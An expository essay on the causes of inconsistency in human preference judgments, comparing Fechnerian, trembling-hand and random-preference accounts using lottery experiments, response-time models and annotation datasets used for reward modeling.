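All of this assumes that a mood lasts for more than one choice, which the random-preference account does not require. If a rater in Condorcet's example draws a new mood for every comparison, their choices will form a cycle a third of the time, even though the ranking in each mood is consistent. Correlated choices within a sitting can therefore support lasting moods, but independent choices can't refute random preferences. Dominance pairs and the triangle inequality don't have this limitation, because their predictions hold however often the mood changes.

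### More time or higher stakes

Researchers could also change the conditions and see which choices change, for example by requiring an extra minute of reading for a randomly chosen half of the comparisons. On the Fechnerian account, the extra minute should reduce the noise scale, and halving that scale would raise a 60 percent choice rate to 69 percent. On the tremble account, it might reduce ω, which would lower the share of wrong choices by the same proportion on every pair, including the easiest. The random-preference account predicts no change, because the extra minute doesn't affect how common each mood is.

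A choice rate that crosses 50 percent as attention increases would instead point to a default. In Xing's attention model, more attention multiplies the effect of the true gap but leaves the default unchanged, so without a default, extra attention can strengthen a majority but never reverse it. If an answer won 56 percent of the time only because of its appealing format, doubling the attention could reduce its share to 32 percent. Raters with more time might also change their criteria, for example by caring more about accuracy, and this would look like a reduced default.

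Financial incentives are harder to design for choices between texts than for choices between gambles. Economists can pay participants according to the lottery they chose, but there is no natural way to base a payment on which chatbot answer someone prefers. A bonus for agreeing with other raters would lead people to predict the majority's choice instead of reporting their own. A bonus for catching planted errors is safer, although it mainly reduces slips and might make raters focus too much on errors.

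### Response times

People take longer to decide when the options are close in value. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer 2018; journal version 2021) uses this regularity to learn about preferences without assuming a particular distribution of errors. In its model, the rater perceives some advantage D of A over B on each occasion and chooses A when D is positive. The underlying preference is the average of D. A majority of choices for A does not guarantee a positive average, as the earlier 70–30 example showed.

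The theorem assumes that a larger advantage in either direction leads to a faster choice. Let p be the share of choices that go to A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A-choices and B-choices made within time t. If

(1 − p)F_B(t) ≤ pF_A(t) for every t,

then the average of D is at least zero. In other words, A must be ahead of B at every time limit, counting only the choices made by then.

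The proof is short. Suppose that an advantage of size d takes exactly time t to recognize. The choices of B within time t are then the occasions when D ≤ −d, and the choices of A within time t are those when D ≥ d. The condition therefore states that P(D ≤ −d) ≤ P(D ≥ d) for every d. Since the average of D is

∫ P(D ≥ d) dd − ∫ P(D ≤ −d) dd,

with both integrals running from zero to infinity, it can't be negative.

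In the 70–30 example, the few strong rejections of A come quickly, while the many mild approvals come slowly, so B leads when the time limit is short and A leads when it is long. The condition therefore fails, which is a sign that the majority choice may be misleading.

Every model with symmetric noise, including the logistic one, satisfies the condition for the better option. A clear failure in both directions would therefore be evidence against ordinary Fechnerian error and for lopsided preferences. Slips that are evenly divided can't cause this failure, however fast they are, because they add equally to both sides. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues allow D to vary because of misperception, changing tastes or differences between people, so satisfying the condition doesn't favor any of the accounts.

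They also derive a sharper prediction for the Fechnerian account. Suppose a rater chooses C over A 80 percent of the time, and half of all these comparisons have ended in a choice of C by nine seconds. On this account, nine seconds is how long the rater takes to recognize an advantage equal to the average gap between C and A. The predicted probability of choosing A over B is then the share of comparisons between C and B in which the rater chooses C within nine seconds. If that share is 70 percent but the rater actually chooses A over B half the time, either the noise or the link between time and value differs between pairs. For texts, the link could easily differ because longer answers take longer to read.

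#### Times in reward learning

Work on reward models uses a more specific theory, the *drift-diffusion model*. Evidence accumulates as a random walk with drift v, the value of answer A minus the value of answer B. The rater chooses A if the walk reaches b before −b, and B otherwise. The probability of choosing A is σ(2bv). *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that the model therefore reduces to Bradley-Terry when nobody records response times.

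Choices alone determine only the product bv. A rater with v = 0.5 and b = 1 chooses A 73 percent of the time, as does a more cautious rater with v = 0.25 and b = 2. But the average decision time is (b/v)·tanh(bv), which is 0.9 for the first rater and 3.7 for the second. Choices and times together identify both v and b.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* applies this to anonymous raters who each make a single choice. Shirali and colleagues had shown that the average reward in this setting cannot be determined from choices alone. The method counts each choice as +1 for A or −1 for B, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the decision time, and takes the average. When b = 1, the weight is 3.0 for a decision at time 0.25, 1.0 at time 0.5, 0.16 at time 1 and 0.004 at time 2. With these weights, each rater's expected contribution equals that rater's v, so the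 average over raters is the average difference in value. In the 70–30 example with logistic errors, the method would converge on the true average of −0.8, even though a narrow majority of choices favor A.

The method can estimate b from the fastest decisions, because their timing depends mostly on the distance from the starting point to the boundary. On data about earlier and later payments, it did as well as a version that was given b in advance, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased no matter how much data there was. But all raters must share the same b, or hasty raters will appear to have strong preferences. Sun and colleagues use a similar model to adapt rewards to new groups of raters from a few examples, and they prove that this is impossible in general with choices alone.

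Xing measured how much information response times contain in the 31,854 comparisons of tilted bars described earlier. Average times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. A single response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap. A single choice carried only 0.0001 bits, largely because the experiment was designed so that each bar was equally likely to be the better one at every gap size. The choice did carry 0.33 bits about which bar was better. Identifying one of four equally common gap sizes would take 2 bits, so response times will be useful mainly as averages over many comparisons.

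Xing argues that response times could distinguish answers that are close in value from answers whose difference is hard to see. The experiment doesn't test this, because it varied the size of the gap, not its visibility. In the drift-diffusion model, the drift rate v is measured in units of the noise in the evidence, so a large but obscure difference produces the same choices and response times as a small, clear one. Telling these cases apart would require an intervention, such as pointing out a hidden flaw to some of the raters.

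### The predictions together

The table collects the main predictions, assuming that only one account is at work.

| Design | Fechnerian | Trembling hand | Random preference | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed repeats | Reversals fall as the gap widens | Same reversal rate on every pair | Reversals depend on how evenly moods split | Memory, learning, deliberate variation |
| Dominance pairs | Mistakes common if the rater judges each copy afresh, rare if misreadings cancel | Mistakes at the usual rate, ω/2 | No mistakes | Overlooked faults |
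| Graded gaps | Mistakes fall toward zero | Mistakes stay at ω/2 | No mistakes if all moods agree; a gradual change if the answers involve a trade-off | Gaps inferred from the choices themselves |
| Triples | Strong transitivity if noise is constant | All three pairs equally reliable | Triangle inequality; transitivity can fail | Noise that varies between pairs |
| One sitting | Errors independent unless impressions last | Errors independent | Choices linked if moods last | Memory, fatigue |
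| More time | Log-odds grow | Mistakes fall in the same proportion on all pairs | No change | Raters adopt new criteria |
| Response times | Close pairs slower | Slips unrelated to the gap | Minority choices can be fast | Reading time, hasty raters |

### A protocol for a preference dataset

Developers could run the most informative of these tests on a small part of a dataset. Suppose 50 raters each attend two sittings a week apart, and every sitting includes:

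- 40 trade-off pairs, such as a thorough answer and a short one, which are the same in both sittings;
- second showings of ten of these pairs, at least 30 comparisons after the originals;
- 20 dominance pairs with a planted error, half of them with the differing words highlighted;
- ten obvious pairs, in which one answer is about something else entirely.

At the end of the second sitting, raters see 20 of the trade-off pairs again, this time with a third button for "no preference". The whole exercise produces 9,000 judgments and takes about 150 hours at one minute per judgment. The software should also record how long each judgment takes.

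If raters choose their favorite nine times in ten on the trade-off pairs, the expected counts are:

| Result | Fechnerian | Trembling hand, ω = 0.2 | Random preference, one mood per sitting | Random preference, new mood each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on obvious pairs, of 1,000 | about 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong on highlighted errors, of 1,000 | about 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong on unmarked errors, of 1,000 | 0 to 500 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
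| Reversals between sittings, of 2,000 | 360 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Reversals within a sitting, of 1,000 | 180 | 180 | 0 | 180 |

Real results will probably fall between the columns. Developers could use the obvious pairs to estimate the tremble rate to within about 0.04, then subtract its effect before interpreting the rest. If raters often chose wrongly when errors were unmarked but rarely when they were highlighted, they would be overlooking errors, and would probably misjudge some ordinary pairs too. If raters reversed more choices between sittings than within them, and their choices on different prompts moved together, that would suggest changing moods. If raters mostly pressed "no preference" on the pairs they had reversed, many of those reversals would have come from indifference, and the small reward gaps for these pairs would be about right.

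These conclusions apply to groups of pairs and raters, not to individual ones. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee for classifying the disagreement on one pair, with 95 percent confidence and a margin of 0.2 on their scale from 0 to 1, requires about 3,800 repeated questions and 15,300 single labels. The protocol also could not reliably identify careless raters, since a rater with a tremble rate of 0.2 would still have a 12 percent chance of getting all 20 obvious pairs right. There may be no clear line between careful and careless raters, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied continuously between annotators, with no separate group of bad ones.

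If raters made no mistakes on the planted errors but reversed their choices as often within sittings as between them, they might be drawing a new preference for every choice or making misjudgments that cancel out between near-identical copies. A third sitting with an extra minute of reading time could help distinguish these explanations. Among 500 pairs shown twice in that sitting, random preferences would still produce about 90 reversals. The Fechnerian account predicts about 12 if the extra minute halves the noise scale.

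## What laboratory experiments have found

Economists have used several of these designs to study choices between lotteries. In the experiment described at the start, 92 students reversed 18.4 percent of their choices on 40 pairs that required a trade-off between risk and reward. They also faced five dominance pairs twice each, in which one lottery was plainly better, usually because it had a 5-percentage-point higher chance of the best prize and a 5-percentage-point lower chance of the worst. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues report that the students picked the worse lottery in only 13 of these 920 choices, or 1.4 percent.

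### Why trembles alone fail

If trembles caused all the reversals on the trade-off pairs, a student who errs with probability e would reverse with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this equal to 0.184 gives e = 0.102, or a tremble rate of about 0.2. Because trembles are equally common on all pairs, the students would then have chosen about 94 dominated lotteries, but they chose only 13.

Allowing for differences between students makes the problem worse. If half of them never erred, the other half would have to err 24 percent of the time to produce the same number of reversals, and the expected number of dominated choices would rise to about 112. The error rate in the dominance pairs, 1.4 percent, would produce about 103 reversals among the 3,680 repeated trade-off choices, but there were 676.

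Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, found that the constant-error model generally performed poorly. The other two models also fit imperfectly. The Fechnerian model predicted more dominance violations than occurred. Under that model, mistakes should have been at least as common in the dominance pairs as in the others, because the difference in average payoff was mostly smaller. The random-preference model predicted no violations, but 13 occurred.

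### How much five pairs can matter

Adding a small tremble to random preferences accounts for those 13 choices. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, fitted several such combinations to the choices of the same students, in two groups of 46. The best-fitting model combined random preferences and trembles with rank-dependent theory, in which people can overweight or underweight a probability depending on how good the outcome is.

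A rough calculation shows that five dominance pairs out of 45 could have a large influence on a comparison like this. A model that predicts a 1.4 percent error rate on dominance pairs gives the 920 recorded choices on those pairs a log-probability of about −68. A model that predicts 10 percent errors gives them about −126, making them about 10²⁵ times less probable. To make up for this, the second model would have to fit choices on the other 40 pairs far better.

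The dominance pairs are legitimate evidence, since a complete account of choice has to cover them, but people may use a different process to choose between them. Prospect theory, for example, assumes that people discard obviously dominated options before evaluating the rest. Someone who did this could still judge the trade-off pairs with Fechnerian error. The experiment therefore rules out a purely Fechnerian account of all 45 pairs, but it doesn't show that random preferences explain the reversals on the 40 trade-off pairs, where nearly all of them occurred. Without the dominance pairs, the same students' choices might have led to a different conclusion.

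Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden also found that trembles became less frequent as the students gained experience. Suppose the true gap between two answers is 5 noise units, and a rater's tremble rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 with practice. A reward model's estimate of the gap, based on choice frequencies, would rise from 2.8 to 4.4 even though the rater's values and judgment had not changed.

### Errors that depend on the comparison

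Researchers have also looked for tests that do not need dominance pairs. One starting point is the *common ratio effect*, in which many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. Dividing both chances of winning in the first pair by four gives the second pair, so a person who maximizes expected utility should prefer the same prize in both pairs.

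Random errors can explain part of this shift but not all of it. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. A Fechnerian chooser who takes the sure $3,000 in 80 percent of choices would take the $3,000 option in the second pair 59 percent of the time. The majority shrinks but stays above one half. Trembles and random preferences over expected-utility functions would leave the 80 percent unchanged, because each function ranks the options in both pairs the same way.

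Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, used data on this effect to test six restrictions on people's choice probabilities. Two passed, one for pooled data and one for individuals. Pooled analysis gets its power from restrictions on how people differ, and all of those failed. This is a reason for caution in reward modeling, which usually pools raters and assumes that the same error formula applies to all of them.

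Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, found that even one person's errors depend on which options are being compared. They gave 138 students a risky bet, with a 25 percent chance of £40, and a safer bet, with a 65 or 90 percent chance of £10. The students compared each bet with sure sums from £4 to £10 and with 10 to 25 percent chances of winning £60. They made every choice at least three times.

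People switch from a bet to an alternative as the alternative improves, and they switch more gradually if the bet's value is noisier. When the alternative was a sure sum, the students switched away from the risky bet more gradually than from the safer one, which suggests that the risky bet's value was noisier. When the alternative was a chance of £60, they switched away from the safer bet more gradually, which suggests that its value was noisier. About 73 percent of the students individually showed this change of pattern, and 14 percent showed the reverse. The basic Fechnerian model can't explain this, because it attaches an independent error to each bet, so the noisier bet should remain noisier whatever the alternative.

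Random preferences explain it quite naturally. Suppose a person's utility for x pounds is x in a bold mood and the square root of x in a cautious one. The bets then have the following values:

| Bet | Equivalent sure sum, cautious and bold | Equivalent chance of £60, cautious and bold |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of £40 | £2.50 and £10.00 | 20% and 17% |
| 65% chance of £10 | £4.23 and £6.50 | 27% and 11% |

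The risky bet's value varies more between moods when measured in sure money, but the safer bet's value varies more when measured as a chance of winning £60. Butler and colleagues reproduced the main patterns in their data with 20 such utility functions, ranging from very cautious to risk-seeking.

A fixed preference can also produce these patterns if the error model takes account of both options at once. Contextual utility, which scales the noise to the range of prizes, explains the choices against sure sums. It fails for the other set because the prizes in those pairs always range from zero to £60. A model by Pavlo Blavatskyy succeeds with both. It first finds c, the best lottery that is no better than either option in any respect. If V is the value of a lottery, the simplest version gives the probability of choosing p over q as

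(V(p) − V(c))/(V(p) − V(c) + V(q) − V(c)).

If q dominates p, then c equals p, and the probability of choosing p is zero. Some models with fixed preferences and noisy judgment are therefore consistent with people rarely making mistakes on dominance pairs. The rarity of these mistakes is evidence against models in which the person judges each option separately. In comparisons of text, the lottery c would correspond roughly to what the two answers share, and a rater who ignored it would rarely make mistakes on two nearly identical copies.

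### Lotteries without a stable order

Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues ran a similar test with 274 people, who did each task six times over two sessions several days apart. One lottery paid €22 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. Another paid €20 with probability 0.8 and otherwise €8. Both paid €17.60 on average. When people stated how much sure money each lottery was worth to them, the first had the higher value in 41 percent of comparisons of these amounts. But when they chose directly between the two lotteries, they took the first only 55 times in 1,644, or 3 percent.

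If errors of judgment are independent, the overlap in stated values should carry over to the choices, but on the random-preference account it need not. A person's caution can vary enough to move both values up and down a great deal, yet they will prefer the second lottery whenever they are at all cautious, because it is less risky. The random-preference account therefore has the same advantage here as it had with the dominance pairs, although neither lottery dominates.

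The same experiment produced a result that neither account can explain in its usual form. People valued each lottery in two ways, as a sure sum and as a chance of winning €120. Based on the median of each person's answers, 143 of the 274 people valued a 25 percent chance of €84 above an 80 percent chance of €22 in sure money, but below it in chances of €120. Only two showed the opposite pattern. Random errors around a fixed value would not be so one-sided. Random preferences would not produce this pattern either if people ranked lotteries consistently in every mood and only their attitude to risk changed between moods.

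Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues think that this is more damaging to the Fechnerian account, which assumes that each option has its own value. That seems fair, but the result is also a problem for anyone who wants to summarize the choices with one number per option. If the order of two lotteries depends on what people compare them with, better data on the noise will not reveal a single underlying scale.

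### Varying choices on purpose

A fourth explanation is that people randomize deliberately. The main evidence is that 71 percent of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants varied their answers when they knew a question would be repeated consecutively.

People could have a good reason to randomize their choices. Suppose someone is unsure how to value risky prizes and judges every option by the less favorable of two standards. One lottery is worth $4 by the first standard and $8 by the second, and another is worth $8 by the first and $4 by the second. Either lottery alone is worth $4 by the less favorable standard, but an even mixture might be worth about $6 by both. This person would prefer the mixture and could create it by alternating between the lotteries. Models of this type also predict that people who randomize will be more prone to certain violations of expected utility, and Agranov and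 Ortoleva found a weak correlation between the two.

Response times support the idea that participants had a plan when the same question was repeated in a row. On hard questions, the median time was 7 seconds for the first answer and 2 seconds for each of the next two, about as long as it took to move the mouse and click. When the repetitions were far apart, the medians were 10, 7 and 6 seconds, which suggests that people reconsidered the question each time. The two kinds of inconsistency may therefore have different causes, even though they often occurred in the same people.

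The behavior also occurs with larger gambles. In a follow-up with ten times the stakes, 13 of 26 students gave different answers to three consecutive repetitions of the same question. So did 16 of 47 students who chose between earlier and later payments, and 24 of 57 who chose how to divide money between themselves and two others. The last two groups are evidence that the behavior extends beyond choices about risk, although these students again knew that the question would be repeated.

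Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the main experiment while recording how participants moved the mouse. They found that 84 percent of participants were inconsistent when repetitions were far apart and 65 percent when they were consecutive. People torn between two options tend to move the mouse along a more curved path toward the one they choose. The paths became much straighter after the first of several consecutive choices but stayed about equally curved across distant repetitions. Adamo and Coricelli see the stable curvature as a sign that people balance their choices over time. It could equally mean that people did not remember the question and found it as hard as before. The straighter paths in consecutive choices are better evidence for deliberate planning.

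The two experiments also differ on dominance questions. When the repetitions were far apart, 24 percent of Adamo and Coricelli's participants answered these inconsistently at least once, compared with 6 percent of Agranov and Ortoleva's. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, nearly all of these inconsistencies came from one question, in which the better lottery offered only an even chance of an extra five cents. A Fechnerian would expect mistakes on such a question, although the inconsistencies involved only about five people.

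### What people do with mixtures

If people alternate between options because they want a mixture, they should choose one when it is offered, and in experiments they often do. *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023) reports that most participants chose to randomize in most questions, even when one option varied over a very wide range of values. But people can use a mixture without preferring it. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which people could mix a larger and a smaller sum of money. More than 70 percent of the mixtures they created gave some probability to the smaller sum, though nobody should want a chance of getting less money.

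Adeney devised a test that gives people lotteries they made earlier as options in a new choice. Suppose someone uses a slider to create a lottery that is 70 percent A and 30 percent B. Later, they can mix A with that lottery. If they chose the original mixture because they liked it best, they should now put all the weight on it. If the 70 percent instead reflects a noisy preference for A, the mixture is worse for them than A because it is partly B, so they should put more than half the weight on A.

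The experiment recruited 900 people online for three versions of the task. In the slider version, about half of the answers people specified were true mixtures. When people saw these mixtures again, 14.8 percent of their responses fitted a strict preference for mixing, less than the 18.2 percent expected from random answers. Noisy preferences fitted 75.7 percent of responses, and some responses fitted both explanations. This is strong evidence against a widespread taste for mixing. The evidence for noisy preferences is weaker than the 75.7 percent figure suggests, because 68.5 percent of responses would have fitted them even if people had answered the second question at random.

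Adeney's category of noisy preferences includes both Fechnerian error and random preferences. Researchers could use the same design to separate them by looking at the exact weights. Any expected-utility function that ranks A above B also ranks A above the mixture, so a person whose random preferences are expected-utility functions should again put 70 percent on A. For a Fechnerian chooser, the difference in value between A and the mixture is 0.3 times the difference between A and B. The log-odds shrink by the same factor, so the predicted weight on A falls to 56 percent.

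Adeney concludes that people would usually be better off always getting the option they choose most often than getting a mixture that matches their choices. This is relevant to the proposal that a language model should give answers in the proportions raters choose them. If the finding applied to text, a rater who picked the thorough answer 70 percent of the time would generally prefer to get it every time, unless the choices reflected different needs at different times.

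People may also choose at random because they have no reason to favor either option. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, distinguish being indifferent between options from being unable to compare them. A person who is indifferent between x and y, and between x and z, must also be indifferent between y and z. Someone who splits evenly on the first two pairs but always prefers y to z is more plausibly unable to compare x with the others. A rater could show this pattern if x is a short answer, y is a thorough one, and z is a copy of y with a misspelling. Correcting the misspelling clearly improves z but does not help the rater decide between brevity and detail. Random preferences could produce the same choices, so the pattern shows only that the rater is not indifferent.

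### Noise in perceiving the numbers

In the Fechnerian account, noise makes choices less reliable but does not favor either option. Research on *cognitive noise* questions this assumption. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford, in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2021), consider a person who chooses between a sure amount C and a larger amount X with probability p. The person perceives both amounts imprecisely and, knowing this, adjusts each impression toward the amounts that usually come up. If the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, the probability of taking the gamble is

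Φ((ln(X/C) − ln(1/p)/β)/(ν√2)),

where ν is the size of the perceptual error and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight the person gives to their own impression. More noise means a larger ν and a smaller β.

Suppose p is 0.58 and the sure amount is $10. A person with perfect perception who cared only about the average payoff would take the gamble whenever X was above $17.24. With β = 0.8, X must be above about $19.80 for the gamble to be attractive, and with β = 0.5, above about $29.70. The person looks averse to risk but is only discounting an unreliable impression of a large number. Extra noise can therefore turn a majority for the gamble into a majority against it, whereas in the ordinary Fechnerian model it moves the choice rate toward one half.

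In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked participants how sure they were that their decisions were the best ones for them. Those who were less sure gave valuations that responded less to changes in the probability of winning. A rater might behave similarly with text. If most answers to a certain kind of question are mediocre, the rater may discount the impression that a long and technical answer is excellent, because that impression is hard to verify. This would bias the rater against answers that are difficult to judge, and collecting more choices under the same conditions would not remove the bias.

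### Whether people correct themselves

If inconsistent choices are mistakes, people should want to change them once they notice. But in an early experiment, reported in Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), most participants who had violated a basic principle of rational choice kept their original choices after reading arguments for and against it.

Later experiments gave people more help in seeing the conflict. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first asked participants which principles they wanted their choices to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider when their choices broke a principle they had selected. Many wanted to follow the standard principles and revised their choices to fit them. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball used a similar method with hypothetical retirement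 investments in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020). The revised choices satisfied most of the principles more often than the original ones did.

These results suggest that many inconsistencies are mistakes by people's own standards. But the results mostly concern conflicts between different questions, and people may change an answer because an experimenter has drawn attention to it. Agranov and Ortoleva asked participants about their inconsistent answers to consecutive repetitions of the same question, and none described the inconsistencies as accidental. Of the 52 participants whose explanations the coders agreed on, 41 said they had varied their answers deliberately and six said they had changed their minds.

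When a rater has reversed a choice, the answer they finally settle on would be better evidence of the cause than their willingness to revise. Suppose the rater prefers the thorough answer nine times in ten, and is reminded of both earlier choices and given time to reread the answers. If the reversal was a misjudgment and rereading halves the noise, the rater should settle on the short answer only about 1 percent of the time. If the rater's moods vary, this should still happen about 10 percent of the time, because the rater decides according to their current mood.

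### From lotteries to texts

The results that depend least on money and probabilities are the most likely to carry over to raters comparing text. People reverse difficult choices much more often than obvious ones, so a constant tremble rate is unlikely to explain most of a rater's inconsistency. Noise also depends on the whole pair of options, and this probably applies even more strongly to text, because two answers can differ in many more ways than two lotteries.

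The 1.4 percent rate of dominance violations may not carry over to comparisons of written answers. In a lottery, the advantage is visible in the numbers on the screen, whereas detecting a false statement in an otherwise good answer may take outside knowledge. The rate is better seen as an indication of how often attentive people choose wrongly when the right choice is easy to see. The rate also depends on who takes part. In Adeney's online experiment, 206 of the 900 participants failed at least one of two comprehension questions.

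Raters probably randomize deliberately less often than participants in lottery experiments do. A rater who compares two answers has no gamble to hedge and usually doesn't know that a pair will come up again. In the experiments on payments over time and on sharing money, people also varied their choices, but only when they expected the choices to be repeated. A rater could still alternate between two good answers to be fair, or to avoid always rewarding the same style.

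The success of random preferences is the hardest result to transfer from lotteries to written answers. With lotteries, economists can represent a person's mood by a single number, their attitude to risk, and this restriction lets them predict how choices and valuations should vary together. Nobody has a comparable restriction on the moods in which a person might read an answer about sleep. Without one, random preferences can fit almost any set of choice rates for trade-off pairs, so a good fit would be much weaker evidence than it is for lotteries.

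## What annotation data show

In most preference datasets, raters never answer the same question twice. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) report in *Rating Roulette* that existing benchmarks for generated text contain no data on how well human raters agree with themselves. Researchers usually report only how well raters agree with one another. For example, Wu reports 63 percent agreement between researchers and raters on the comparisons Anthropic collected. As with the two crowds of 100 raters described earlier, this figure alone doesn't show whether individuals change their answers or hold settled but different opinions.

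### Near-duplicates in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for questions that raters had happened to answer more than once. In PRISM, people chat with language models and rate the answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are, also out of 100. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning, with 1 for identical prompts. They kept pairs rated by the same person if the similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by 15 points or more.

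By this measure, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7 percent) were inconsistent. Both figures include many reasonable differences in rating. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had the same prompt and the same answer. Nearly all the others had the same prompt but different answers, which people may well rate differently. In a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, 54 to 55 percent were inconsistent whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical. This suggests that the differences in rating came mostly from the answers.

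The PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful. One such pair, for example, had a question about how a school records grades and another about what personal details it keeps. In 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater had scored the more harmful prompt higher by more than 15 points, and the researchers count these same ratings as consistent later in the paper. The other three pairs are better evidence, because the researchers considered the two prompts equivalent. Raters' scores for these equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of 281 cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

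For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. The two scores in each pair differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Those three scores form three pairs, so they may account for three of the 44. The researchers selected these pairs for being inconsistent, so the pairs show that large changes happen but not how often. Estimating a rate would also require the number of exact repeats that received similar scores.

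These are all ratings, and a rating can change without reversing a choice. If someone rates an answer 87 one day and 54 another, their choice between it and a second answer changes only if the second answer's score is between 54 and 87. A rater who scores every answer 20 points lower on some days would look inconsistent in this study but would still choose the same answer in every pair.

### Removing inconsistent raters

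Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistent raters judge differently from consistent ones. For each PluriHarms rater, they calculated the variance of the ratings for prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided it by the variance expected from an equally large random selection of that person's ratings. Raters with above-median ratios, the less consistent half, gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average. Removing them reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. In a simulation in the appendix with five raters per prompt, the majority changed for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half and for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half.

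The researchers conclude that inconsistency is biased toward permissive judgments. But their ratio isn't based on repeated questions. Someone who gives 90 to every prompt about weapons gets a low ratio, while someone who gives 95 to a request for bomb-making instructions and 20 to a question about the history of gunpowder gets a high one. Some of the "inconsistent" raters may therefore be making finer distinctions, which could also explain why their average ratings are lower. Developers can change many labels by choosing which raters to keep, but this result gives them little reason to prefer the consistent half.

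### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 exact repeats into four categories. They classed 25 as *non-attitudes*, in which the rater has no real preference and answers because the task requires an answer. Another 14 were *constructed preferences*, which the rater forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Four were *measurement artifacts*, in which there were signs of a problem such as the rater misunderstanding the task or not reading the answer. One was a *genuine preference*, which they described as real but not yet settled.

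The category depended largely on the type of content. All 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes, as were seven of the eight factual questions. None of the other cases were. This pattern supports the categories less than it appears to, because the researchers classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that type of content.

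These categories overlap only partly with the three accounts of inconsistent choice:

| Category | Example from PRISM | Closest account | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 | Trembling hand with ω = 1 | The rater has no preference to depart from |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about a controversial celebrity rated 87 and 54 | Random preference | Some changes follow irrelevant wording |
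| Measurement artifact | An answer that merely repeats the question rated 47 and 1 | Trembling hand | A misunderstanding can be consistent |
| Genuine preference | Agreement with a political statement rated 63 and 85 | Random preference or Fechnerian | Two ratings cannot separate a new opinion from a misjudgment |

Non-attitudes fit none of the three accounts, which all assume that the rater has some preference when choosing. They may do little harm in pairwise data if raters without a preference choose at random, because the Bradley-Terry gap is then zero. But if these raters tend to pick the longer answer, the reward model will learn to favor length.

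Constructed preferences fit the random-preference account when the considerations behind them are legitimate. A rater might score the same neutral answer differently because they value balance on one occasion and directness on another. This doesn't explain the ratings of the two reactor requests, since no reasonable preference would make one harmless and the other as harmful as possible. The change in ratings resembles a default in Xing's attention model, which is a tendency unrelated to the value of the options.

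Some misunderstandings don't make a rater's answers inconsistent. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give the same answers every time and still disagree with a rater who takes it to mean "supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this can't be detected by repeating questions.

The taxonomy also has no category for ordinary Fechnerian error, and some of the 14 constructed preferences could be errors of this kind. The rater who gave the neutral answer 87 and then 54 may have changed standards, or may not have noticed the first time that the answer was evasive. The researchers acknowledge that different mental processes can produce the same scores.

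### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that better noise models could handle all of this, for instance by giving each rater a separate reliability. They reply that the four categories need different remedies. Developers should discard a non-attitude, reword a confusing instruction and keep a genuine minority view, but a single reliability parameter would treat all three as noise. This is a good reply, and it doesn't depend on their finding about permissive raters. A richer model could include a separate term for each kind of response, but choices alone would not determine the values of those terms.

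A simpler explanation of the data is that raters weren't paying attention. The researchers answer that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the content and wording of the prompt. But attention can also vary with content. A conscientious rater may read a medical answer closely and barely glance at a greeting, so passing a check on one item is weak evidence of attention on the others. Several of the published examples, including the greeting, also have a score of exactly 50, which might sometimes mean that the rater left the control in the middle of the scale.

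Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging over a large dataset removes random errors but not effects of wording that push many raters in the same direction. They are answering the possible objection that inconsistencies average out and that current training methods work well enough. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in the data that companies use, or whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also think that human ratings will remain important for safety and personalization even if developers rely more on tasks with checkable answers.

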